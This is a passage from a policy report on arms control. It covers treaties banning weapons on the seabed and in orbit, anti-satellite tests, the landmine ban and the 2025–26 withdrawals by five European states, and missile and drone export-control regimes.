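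The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) forbids parties to "emplant or emplace" weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Closer to shore, the ban does not apply to the coastal state, which may put nuclear weapons on the seabed there. The treaty also allows conventional mines and the underwater microphones that navies use to track submarines. American officials told the Senate that a submarine resting on the bottom would still count as a ship and so remain legal.

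The Moon Agreement of 1979 adds a ban on any threat or use of force on the Moon. Few countries have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Many governments dislike its description of the Moon's resources as the "common heritage of mankind", which could oblige them to share the benefits of mining. Saudi Arabia, the only party to withdraw, left in January 2024. The agreement's lack of violations is weak evidence that it works, because the countries most able to put weapons on the Moon never joined.

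ENMOD's ban on hostile changes to the environment applies only to "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean several months or about a season. "Severe" meant serious harm to people, natural resources or the economy. An army could therefore cause rain over a small area for a few weeks without violating the treaty, as long as the damage was minor.

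### Were the weapons worth having?

The simplest explanation for the lack of known breaches is that the banned weapons were of little use. Scharre and Lamberth stress this factor most. In *Evolution of Treaties*, which is based partly on interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts, Bennett (2025) also lists weapons of "relative military obsolescence" among the areas where treaties have succeeded.

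A nuclear missile fixed to the seabed has few advantages over one on a submarine. The submarine can move to avoid detection, and its crew can guard and repair the missile. Another navy that found an unattended launcher in international waters could disable it or take it away.

Bombs in orbit are also inconvenient. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, and because the Earth turns beneath it, each orbit crosses the equator about 2,500 km west of the previous one. The satellite therefore passes near a given target only about twice a day, while a land-based missile can be launched at any time and arrive in about half an hour. A country that always wanted a bomb within reach of a target would need many satellites, which would be very hard to repair.

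Soviet planners did see some value in orbital weapons. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) explains that American warning radars faced north, so a warhead sent south over Antarctica could avoid them. In 1967, months after signing the Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union was testing a weapon that would enter orbit, travel part of the way round the Earth and then slow down to fall on its target. The United States accepted the argument that the treaty covered only weapons that completed a full orbit.

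Stein thinks the weapon violated the spirit of the treaty, but says Washington tolerated it because it was too inaccurate to threaten American nuclear forces. The Soviet Union first launched the rocket in 1965, before the treaty was signed, so its designers probably did not choose a partial orbit to get around the treaty. SALT II would have banned such weapons. It never took effect, but the Soviet Union still retired its own in 1983. By then its submarines could also attack from unexpected directions.

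This case fits fairly well with the explanation that the bans have held because the weapons had little military value, but that explanation may not hold in future. Stein says that China has tested a similar weapon and that Russia's new Sarmat missile can fly the southern route to avoid American defences.

### Simple rules, made early

These rules were also easy to agree on because nobody had to give anything up. The Seabed Treaty covered an area that had no nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly approved the draft in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. No navy had seabed launchers to defend, and no factory depended on making them. A complete ban also avoids arguments about how many weapons each side may keep.

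ENMOD is a useful test of this explanation because its rule was neither simple nor early. American aircraft had already seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to make supply routes muddy, and the treaty's threshold is hard to apply. Yet no breach of ENMOD has been established since it took effect in 1978. A more likely reason it has held is that nobody has found a reliable way to use the weather as a weapon. The American operation had uncertain results, and the United States ended it years before ENMOD.

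Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, but Iraq had signed ENMOD without ratifying it. ENMOD also covers only the manipulation of natural processes, and burning oil probably does not count.

### Would anyone notice a breach?

Fear of being caught is a weaker explanation, because radars and telescopes can track most satellites but cannot reliably show whether one carries a nuclear weapon. The Outer Space Treaty gives members a right to visit one another's stations on the Moon, but not to inspect satellites.

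Parties to the Seabed Treaty may observe one another's activities beyond the 12-mile zone if they do not interfere. If they remain suspicious, they must consult the country responsible, and can normally inspect only by agreement. They can then complain to the Security Council. If nobody can identify the owner of a suspicious object, the party that found it may inspect it after inviting countries in the region to take part.

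Few countries can search the deep ocean, and surveyors have mapped less than a third of the ocean floor in detail. Other navies would probably notice the ships needed to build a large launch site, but they might miss a single container holding a weapon. The absence of known breaches is therefore weaker evidence that the seabed ban has held than it would be if inspectors regularly visited the seabed. Governments could accept poor monitoring, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts, because a hidden seabed missile would have given a cheater little advantage.

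### Russia's new weapons

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. The Seabed Treaty does not cover it because it travels through the water after a submarine launches it. Russia would break the treaty if it placed one in a launcher on the ocean floor beyond the 12-mile zone.

Press reports have also described a Russian ballistic missile called Skif that would wait on the seabed until it received an order to launch. The treaty would clearly forbid this in international waters, but Russia could legally place the missile near its own coast. There is no public evidence that Russia has placed one where the treaty forbids it.

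The more serious case is in space. In February 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. The officials did not say that Russia had put such a weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty does not forbid developing one on the ground, so Russia could do most of the work without breaking the treaty.

Stein describes a Russian satellite that may have been testing whether electronics could survive in its unusual, high-radiation orbit. The satellite appears to have failed. Its orbit is suggestive but does not show that the satellite carried a weapon.

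Russia has a stronger reason to want a nuclear weapon in orbit now than the Soviet Union did in 1967. In a war then, the Soviet Union would have needed to destroy only a few American satellites, and it could have attacked them one at a time. Today SpaceX alone has thousands of Starlink satellites, which Ukraine uses for military communications, and the United States plans to put missile interceptors in orbit under its Golden Dome programme. A nuclear explosion could disable many satellites at once. An American nuclear test in space in 1962 eventually damaged or destroyed about a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

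Such an explosion would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, which is a good reason not to use the weapon. But if Russia does put one in orbit, that will suggest the treaty had held more because earlier orbital weapons had little value than because its rule is simple, since the rule has not changed.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said the text should have called for a ban on all weapons in space. Russia remained bound by the treaty, but its veto showed that the council could not act against a Russian breach without Russia's consent.

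### Shooting down satellites

No treaty specifically bans testing anti-satellite weapons, but the superpowers showed some restraint in the 1980s. The Soviet Union last tested its orbital interceptor, a satellite that blew up near its target, in 1982. In 1983 it promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space. After an American fighter aircraft destroyed a satellite with a missile in September 1985, Congress barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. The US Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988.

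The restraint applied mainly to tests. Stein writes that the Soviet interceptor stayed in service until 1993 and that Soviet engineers kept working on other weapons. In 1987 they launched a prototype laser weapon, though Mikhail Gorbachev had forbidden them to test its laser in orbit. The spacecraft turned too far, fired its engine in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

Apart from an American missile-defence experiment in 1986, no country deliberately destroyed a spacecraft in orbit again until 2007. Four countries have now done so with missiles launched from the ground or a ship:

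| Year | Country | Approximate altitude | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | China | 865 km | Over 3,500 pieces |
| 2008 | United States | 250 km | About 175 pieces |
| 2019 | India | 280 km | About 60 pieces in the first days |
| 2021 | Russia | 480 km | Over 1,500 pieces at first, later over 1,800 |

The American operation was officially meant to stop a failed satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. Debris in low orbits meets more air and soon falls, while debris from the higher-altitude Chinese test can stay in orbit for decades. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773, or about 40 percent, are still in orbit.

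The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that countries could give up destructive anti-satellite tests without losing much militarily. A missile that can travel 2,000 km can usually carry the same load about 1,000 km straight up, so many missile-defence interceptors can already reach low satellites. Satellites follow predictable paths and are easier to hit than warheads surrounded by decoys. A government can therefore use a missile-defence test to check that its weapon works, without destroying a satellite. Debris from a destructive test also threatens everyone's satellites, including those of the country that conducted it.

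This is a good argument against the tests, but some governments evidently thought the prestige or the warning to rivals was worth the danger from debris. India and Russia held their tests after the Chinese test had shown how much debris one explosion could make. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December the UN General Assembly called on all countries to do the same, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space, calls for urgent actions* reports that 38 UN members, including every EU country, had made the promise by the summer of 2026. The United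 States is the only one of the 38 that has destroyed a satellite with such a missile.

There has been no known destructive anti-satellite test since Russia's in November 2021. The pledge probably has little to do with this so far, because China, India and Russia have not made it. An earlier gap between tests, from 1986 to 2007, was also much longer, and no such pledge existed then. The pledge also does not ban building or keeping the missiles.

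### The UN talks in 2026

A UN working group is due to recommend ways to prevent an arms race in space. The group will meet for two five-day sessions a year until 2028, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Russia and China want a binding treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States and its allies have generally preferred voluntary rules of behaviour, although the EU also supports binding agreements in future.

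The group's first session, in April 2025, stalled over old disputes, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists found the third session, in July 2026, somewhat more constructive, but countries still disagreed about which weapons to regulate and how to check compliance. Proposals at that session included advance notice of close approaches to other satellites and a promise not to deliberately create large amounts of debris. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) recommended both.

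The American announcement about weapons in orbit made agreement harder. According to the Tehran Times' *Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba condemn any move to weaponize*, the five countries jointly called the announcement a dangerous step at the fourth session, on 24 November 2026, and asked for negotiations on a binding treaty. They said a Chinese and Russian draft was a useful starting point.

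That draft would ban interceptors in orbit, which the United States wants for Golden Dome, but it would let China and Russia keep the ground-launched missiles they have already tested against satellites. The American pledge also favours the United States, because it already knows that its missiles can hit a satellite.

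## Why did states leave the ban on landmines?

Between December 2025 and February 2026, five European countries left the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines because they wanted the option of using them against Russia. These mines explode when a person steps on them or comes near. More than 100 countries had them when governments agreed to the ban, and most of those countries gave them up. The bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed didn't require any country to remove weapons, because none had put any there.

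### Rules that armies ignored

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 set the first modern limits on mines. It has five protocols, and a country must accept at least two to join.

| Protocol | Adopted | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | No weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Limits on where and how armies lay mines and booby-traps |
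| III | 1980 | No air-dropped incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians |
| IV | 1995 | No lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| V | 2003 | Duty to clear unexploded munitions after a war |

The original Protocol II allowed armies to use mines but required them not to aim mines at civilians, to take precautions in towns, and to record the location of planned minefields. These rules applied mainly to wars between countries, but many of the worst minefields of the period were laid in civil wars, as in Angola and Cambodia. By 1995 only about 50 countries had joined the convention. Project Ploughshares says Protocol II had limited support and poor adherence.

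Even an army that followed the rules could leave dangerous mines behind. Soldiers lose maps, floods move mines, and a minefield laid far from any village may be farmland twenty years later.

The ban on blinding lasers has been much more successful than the ban on landmines. Scharre and Lamberth say it has worked "remarkably well to date" and credit its simplicity, since armies know exactly what they may not do. It was also easy to accept because no army depended on such lasers, though some were close to use. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the United States cancelled one of its own that October. The ban therefore probably stopped a few programmes. It still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors, which armies find more useful.

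Governments adopted the laser ban at a conference in Vienna in 1995 but failed to agree on mines. The following year they amended Protocol II to cover civil wars and to require that metal detectors could find every anti-personnel mine. Mines outside marked, fenced and guarded areas had to self-destruct. No more than one in ten could fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup had to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. Long-lasting mines stayed legal inside the guarded areas, and countries could delay some of the new requirements for nine years.

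### A ban without the major powers

Campaigners wanted a complete ban, but the convention's members worked by consensus, so any country that relied on mines could block it. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 countries in Ottawa and ended it by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada and other small and middle powers then worked outside the UN's usual disarmament forums with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private organisations.

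The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 and asked to keep using mines in Korea, to keep anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines, and to be able to withdraw if its supreme national interests were threatened. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out. A total of 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Convention on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999.

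Negotiations that required consensus would probably have given the major powers the exceptions they wanted. The Ottawa negotiators agreed on a strict ban instead, but it did not bind the countries with the largest stocks of landmines.

### What the ban requires

Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks, apart from a small number of mines kept for training, and ten years to clear the mined land they control. Members can extend the clearance deadline for countries that need more time, as many have. No country may join with reservations, so none can exempt a particular border.

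The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It bans all such mines, including improvised ones made by rebel groups. Mines designed to be set off by vehicles remain legal, even if they have a device that explodes when someone tries to remove the mine. A soldier may also set off a mine by remote control after seeing the target. These legal weapons can still kill civilians, for example when a bus drives over an anti-vehicle mine.

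The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions applies the same approach to weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then act much like mines. It gives members eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. It allows weapons with fewer than ten larger bombs if each bomb can find a single target and disarm itself. By the end of 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, but the United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined.

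### What the mine ban achieved

Neither treaty has inspectors. The campaigners do much of the monitoring of the mine ban, in a yearly report called Landmine Monitor. Human Rights Watch contributed to the latest edition and summarises it in *Landmines* (2026). By November 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Of the 162 members, 157 report that they have no stockpile. Thirty-two have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026, about thirty years after the war there ended.

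Production has also fallen. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor now lists 15 that make them or have not ruled out doing so, all outside the treaty. Five of these, including Russia, India and Poland, appear to be producing or developing mines.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Landmine Monitor recorded roughly 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The number rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. Rounded figures for recent years, several of them reported by The Insider, a Russian news site, and UN News (2025), show a fall followed by three annual increases:

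| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,100 |
| 2021 | 5,500 |
| 2022 | 4,700 |
| 2023 | 5,800 |
| 2024 | 6,300 |
| 2025 | 6,900 |

These totals include people hurt by anti-vehicle mines, cluster munitions and other unexploded weapons. Improvised mines killed or injured 1,530 people in 2025, more than any other kind of explosive device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, make most of these mines.

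Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty, accounted for half of all casualties in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Syria's total rose by more than 50 percent to 1,602 as refugees went home after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. Syria therefore added more than 530 casualties, over four-fifths of the worldwide increase. So the recent rise mostly results from old and new wars in countries outside the treaty, not from the European withdrawals.

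The destruction of stockpiles is better evidence that the ban worked than the fall in casualties after 1999. Armies rarely destroy millions of working weapons unless they have to, and the treaty set a deadline for doing so. Casualties could also have fallen because several wars ended and donors paid for mine clearance.

### Five countries leave

No country left the mine ban in its first 26 years. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. All five belong to NATO and border Russia. They said the threat from Russia had grown since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that they should not deny themselves a weapon Russia was using on a large scale. Finland and Poland had joined the ban only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed much less likely.

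Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) gives the dates when the states filed their withdrawal notices, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. The plans in the table come mainly from The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) and Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób*, which both report on Landmine Monitor 2026.

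| Country | Gave notice | Left | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Said in 2025 that it had no current plans to acquire them |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Reportedly wants to use EU money to buy them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | In talks with Poland and Ukraine about production |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | To start making one million in 2028 |
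| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | To acquire almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers |

None of the five is publicly known to have laid anti-personnel mines since leaving. Poland has gone furthest towards making them. On the day it left, its deputy defence minister said it would use them to defend its eastern border (Arab News, *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, 2026). Polish production could begin as early as the end of 2026, according to Landmine Monitor, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies. If Poland buys all the mines it plans to, its stock will equal about a quarter of the number that the treaty's members have destroyed.

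Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. It had never owned cluster munitions, but its government argued that they would help a small army stop a large attacking force and that Russia was using them in Ukraine. No other member has followed, but Yusupov (2026) wrote in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that new threats of countries buying cluster munitions had appeared that summer.

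The threat from Russia explains the timing of the withdrawals, but it did not make them inevitable. Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, has stayed in both treaties. Its border is only about 200 km long, compared with Finland's 1,340 km, so it has less ground to defend. Norway also hosted the Oslo negotiations and has long paid for mine clearance abroad, so leaving would be more embarrassing for its government.

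### The exit rule

A member that wants to leave the mine ban must explain its reasons and wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The negotiators did not want countries to drop the ban when they were most tempted to lay mines.

This rule also gives a threatened country a reason to leave before it is attacked. Poland gave notice in August 2025, but if Russia had attacked in January 2026, Poland would still have had to obey the ban until the war ended. The rule may have made the five governments act sooner, though it did not cause the withdrawals.

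### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine could not withdraw as the other states had because it was already at war. Instead, it announced on 18 July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty until the war with Russia ended. Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry said Russia's use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine also argued that it could not have foreseen such a war when it ratified the treaty in 2005. International law sometimes lets a country suspend a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances.

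The argument that countries can suspend this treaty during a war is weak. Its members agreed to obey it under any circumstances, and the withdrawal rule specifically covers countries at war, so the negotiators clearly foresaw that possibility. Suspension would also make the wartime rule pointless, because a country that could not withdraw could suspend the treaty instead.

Austria, Belgium, Norway, Switzerland and others formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. In December 2025 a meeting of the treaty's members rejected the suspension and said the obligations apply during armed conflict, according to *States Parties Affirm*, an account by the charity Norwegian People's Aid. But the treaty provides no penalty, and the decision did not change Ukraine's conduct. Human Rights Watch says Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including some dropped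 by drones.

Ukraine had trouble complying even before the suspension. It inherited millions of Soviet mines and missed its 2010 deadline for destroying them. In late 2024 it accepted anti-personnel mines from the United States, which the treaty bans members from acquiring.

The members met again in Geneva on 30 November 2026, with Zambia presiding, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties*. That day the vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which helps victims of war, said that any use of these mines by anyone "must be condemned" (ICRC, 2026). The meeting was due to run until 4 December, and members normally adopt decisions on the last day.

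### Are the mines worth the harm?

The main military argument for anti-personnel mines is that they slow an attacker while the defender brings up troops, and cover ground that a small army cannot guard. The ban allows anti-vehicle mines, which can do some of this, but soldiers on foot can remove them at night if nothing stops them. Anti-vehicle mines also do little against infantry attacks. When the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that Russia was now leading its attacks with infantry instead of armoured vehicles.

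Supporters also point to Ukraine's failed 2023 counter-offensive, which Russian minefields slowed badly. But the Russian defences combined anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines with trenches, artillery and attack helicopters, so the battle does not show how much the anti-personnel mines added. According to Portal Obronny, Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International told a press conference on Landmine Monitor 2026 that, while Poland was deciding to leave, nobody had presented data showing that the mines were effective in Ukraine.

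An older study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), also found that the mines had usually had little or no effect on the outcome of the 26 conflicts it examined, all since 1940. The Red Cross committee, which produced the study, was campaigning for a ban at the time, but a retired British brigadier wrote it and other officers endorsed its findings. A mine can also be useful without deciding a war, for example by delaying an attack for a few hours.

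Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, doubts that mines are much use in a war that now depends on drones, and asked how they could protect anyone from a drone attack, according to The Insider. Armies want mines for use against infantry, because a minefield can hold soldiers in place long enough for the defender's drones to hit them. But drones can also find and attack infantry without mines, which may reduce the need for minefields.

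Civilians made up 84 percent of the casualties in 2025 whose status was known, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children. The recorded figures probably overstate the civilian share in countries at war, because armies often keep their own losses secret. Landmine Monitor recorded only 275 casualties in Ukraine that year, which almost certainly leaves out many soldiers. Mines also remain dangerous long after they are laid. Ukraine's mine action authorities say that about 132,000 square kilometres, or 22 percent of the country, may be contaminated by mines and other explosives, though surveys usually find that much suspect land is safe.

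Poland and Finland could reduce the harm by storing their mines until an attack looks likely, fencing and mapping minefields, and using mines that disarm themselves. A well-organised army on its own border can take these precautions, which resemble the 1996 rules, more easily than the armies and rebels responsible for most of today's casualties. But they may fail once a front line moves and soldiers have to lay mines in a hurry.

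The case for anti-personnel mines on NATO's eastern border is plausible but unproven. The five governments have not published evidence that these mines would add enough to anti-vehicle mines, artillery and drones to justify the risk to their own people.

### Did the ban restrain countries that never joined?

Supporters of the mine ban say it made landmines shameful even for states outside the treaty. NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) claims that the stigma reaches "far beyond States Parties alone".

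The United States is the best example of a state that limited its use of anti-personnel mines without joining the ban. It hardly used them for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and it stopped making them in 1997. When it sent some to Ukraine, nearly three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, it chose mines that stop working after a set time and asked Ukraine not to use them in populated areas. Governments also almost stopped openly selling anti-personnel mines to each other.

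But American restraint began before the ban. Congress halted mine exports in 1992, and American forces mostly fought weaker enemies abroad, where fixed minefields were of little use. The treaty may have strengthened that restraint, but the Trump administration loosened the limits on mines in 2025. Landmine Monitor reports that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

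Countries with a stronger military reason to use mines showed less restraint. India and Pakistan laid large minefields along their border during the crisis of 2001–02. Myanmar's army has used mines for as long as the treaty has existed. Russia rejected the ban but accepted the amended Protocol II in 2005, which bound it to rules on how mines may be used. Yet Human Rights Watch reported that Russian forces used modified civilian drones to scatter mines in and around the city of Kherson, killing dozens of civilians.

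The stigma against landmines persists, since Lebanon joined the ban in 2026 while fighting continued on its territory. But Russia was among the countries it restrained least, and Russia's mines were the ones that most worried the five states that left.

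## Can agreements restrain the trade in arms and missiles?

Members of the mine ban may not sell anti-personnel mines to anyone. Most other conventional weapons are legal to sell, so agreements on the arms trade mainly try to keep them from certain buyers. Some of these agreements are supplier groups, in which governments whose companies make a sensitive technology agree on a common list of goods to control. Each government then decides under its own law whether to allow an export. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is legally binding and open to every country. Before its members approve an export, they must consider whether anyone would use the weapons to commit serious crimes.

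### Four supplier groups

| Group | Founded | Members | What it covers | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material, reactors and related equipment | India's nuclear test of 1974 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 and the EU | Chemicals, germs and equipment that could help make weapons | Iraq's gas attacks on Iran |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, drones and their parts | The spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons |
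| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | The end of the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc |

India made the plutonium for its first test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Iraq bought many of the ingredients for its poison gas from Western companies. If one country had tightened its rules, the buyer could have gone to another. Groups of supplier countries try to prevent this by sharing information about exports they have refused. Australia Group members, for example, agree to consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused.

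The rules leave room for exceptions. In 1992 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed not to sell reactors to a country that is not a recognised nuclear power unless IAEA inspectors can check all its nuclear material. In 2008 they exempted India, under strong American pressure. China, which joined the group in 2004, has built reactors in Pakistan, arguing that a deal made before it joined covered them.

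The lists also influence countries outside the groups. The EU bases its export law on them, according to SIPRI, and many other governments copy them. The Australia Group (2026) reports that Albania and Montenegro formally committed to its rules in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015.

### How the missile regime works

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) puts the most sensitive goods in Category I. These include rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their main subsystems, and the factories that make them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that members should have a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, approving them only rarely, and should never export the factories. Members have more freedom to export Category II goods, which cover less sensitive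 parts and drones that fly at least 300 km with a lighter load.

The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime based its limits on a payload of 500 kg, the least they expected a country's first nuclear warhead to weigh, and a range of 300 km, the shortest they considered useful for a strategic strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021). In 1993 members extended the rules to missiles meant for chemical and biological weapons. These weapons can be much lighter, so officials now also have to judge a buyer's intentions.

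A manufacturer cannot avoid Category I just by advertising a smaller load, because most aircraft can carry more if they take less fuel. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) tells governments to account for this trade-off. It also defines range as the distance a drone can fly one way with full tanks and no wind, even if its radio link would fail much sooner.

Suppose a company advertises a drone that carries 400 kg for 600 km. The drone can take off with 700 kg of payload and fuel combined, and it burns 0.5 kg of fuel per kilometre. With a 500 kg payload, it has room for only 200 kg of fuel, so its range is

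(700 − 500) ÷ 0.5 = 400 km

and the drone belongs in Category I. If it burned 0.8 kg per kilometre, it could carry 500 kg only 250 km and would stay in Category II. The calculation assumes that the airframe can hold the extra load and that the heavier payload does not increase fuel consumption. Officials need engineering data to check such assumptions, and FAS's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* notes that a drone's real capability can be harder to work out than a ballistic missile's.

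### What did the regime stop?

In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on the Condor II, a ballistic missile meant to carry about 500 kg roughly 1,000 km. They depended on European companies for much of the technology. All three abandoned the project. The Arms Control Association says the Missile Technology Control Regime has been credited with slowing or stopping this and several other programmes. Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan also shelved or ended missile or space rocket projects. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed ballistic missiles, partly to improve their chances of joining the regime.

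Export controls were only part of the reason the Condor failed. Egypt pulled out after American agents exposed a 1988 attempt to smuggle missile materials to it. Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, wanted better relations with Washington and cancelled the project in the early 1990s. Iraq lost a war and had to accept UN disarmament. The controls made the missile slower and more expensive to build, which probably made the project easier for Menem to give up.

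North Korea was much harder to stop because it did not need members' permission or much of their technology. By most accounts it obtained Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt around 1980, learned to copy them, and sold them to Iran, Syria and others. Iran and Pakistan based longer-range missiles on a later North Korean design. Iran also became a supplier, sending missile production equipment to Syria.

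In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen. The United States allowed the delivery because it found no international law against it. The UN Security Council banned North Korean missile exports in 2006. Russia, a member of both the council and the Missile Technology Control Regime, has nevertheless fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine since the end of 2023.

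### Treating drones like fighter aircraft

The American MQ-9 Reaper drone can carry well over 500 kg for well over 300 km, so it falls in Category I. For years the United States sold such drones to very few countries. The Congressional Research Service lists only France, Germany, Italy and Britain as buyers. It also cites press and expert reports that China and the United Arab Emirates export Category I drones. Neither country is a member of the regime, and the Emirates denies making or exporting such drones.

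From 2017 the United States asked the other MTCR members to relax the rules for slower drones. They did not agree, so in July 2020 the United States began treating some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. The Biden administration kept this policy. In September 2025 the State Department said it would also review requests for drones in much the same way as requests for fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s.

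Two further American rules in 2026 eased exports of civilian drones but kept the stricter controls on those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The second, which took effect in August, allowed many drones with a flight time of less than three hours to be exported to most destinations without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* (2026). China then eased exports of drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours, but tightened its controls on some components. *How China’s drone export control adjustments help balance development and security* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says this would help keep Chinese industry competitive.

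Supporters of the American changes argue that the old policy mostly restrained the United States. The Military Times opinion article *How Washington's drone policy is catching up to reality* (2025) says China and Turkey won sales and influence that American companies could have had. The regime also does not cover piloted aircraft, although an F-16 can carry a much heavier weapon than a Reaper. It is hard to see why a Reaper would be more dangerous in the hands of a buyer that a government would trust with an F-16.

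Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the drone rules could make it easier to justify relaxing those for conventionally armed missiles. His warning looks reasonable now. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues for exporting faster and more lethal American missiles as well as drones, and, according to a Russian press report, a US strategy from August 2026 allows for further easing of missile controls. The regime's text has not changed, but other members that want to reinterpret it can now cite the American example.

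### Russia's veto at Wassenaar

Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement must agree to any addition to its control lists. Russia, a member, has blocked many additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech* says the group agreed to no significant additions in 2023 or 2024, so quantum computers and machines that 3D-print metal were left out.

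The Wassenaar Arrangement's rules allow any member to withhold its consent, so Russia is within its rights when it blocks decisions, although Wasil and colleagues give this as their example of non-compliance. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, the other members can't expel Russia because that would need a unanimous vote, including Russia's own.

The group can still agree on less contentious changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and says members dropped controls on some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The group's next plenary is due in December 2026. The Australia Group, which Russia never joined, updated its lists in June 2026.

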